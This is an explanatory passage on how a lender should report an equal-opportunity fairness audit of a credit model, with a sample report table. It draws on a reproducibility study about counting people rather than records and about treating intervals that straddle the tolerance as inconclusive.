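A reader can't judge a claim that a model is "within tolerance" without knowing how the lender tested it. For equal opportunity, our lender's report might contain the following.

| Item | Our lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Equal true positive rates, computed on final decisions |
| Groups | A and B as applicants reported them, with the share who gave no answer |
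| Tolerance | 5 points, fixed before the test |
| Sample per cell | A: 300 would repay, 300 would default. B: 120 and 280 |
| Gap and 95% interval | 10 points, from 0.6 to 19.4 |
| Date | When the lender made the decisions, and how long it then followed repayment |
| Decision threshold | Approval at a score of 0.5 or above, for both groups |
| Result | Inconclusive |

The entry for the sample should count people rather than records. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, compares error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. In its diabetes data, two groups just above that minimum had 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, but these came from 38 and 24 patients. Several records from one patient carry less information than the same number from different patients, so an interval that treats the records as independent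 will be too narrow.

The same study reran its audits with different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. This changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the 5-point limit, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. A lender whose interval contains its tolerance should therefore report an inconclusive result, even if the measured gap is below the tolerance.
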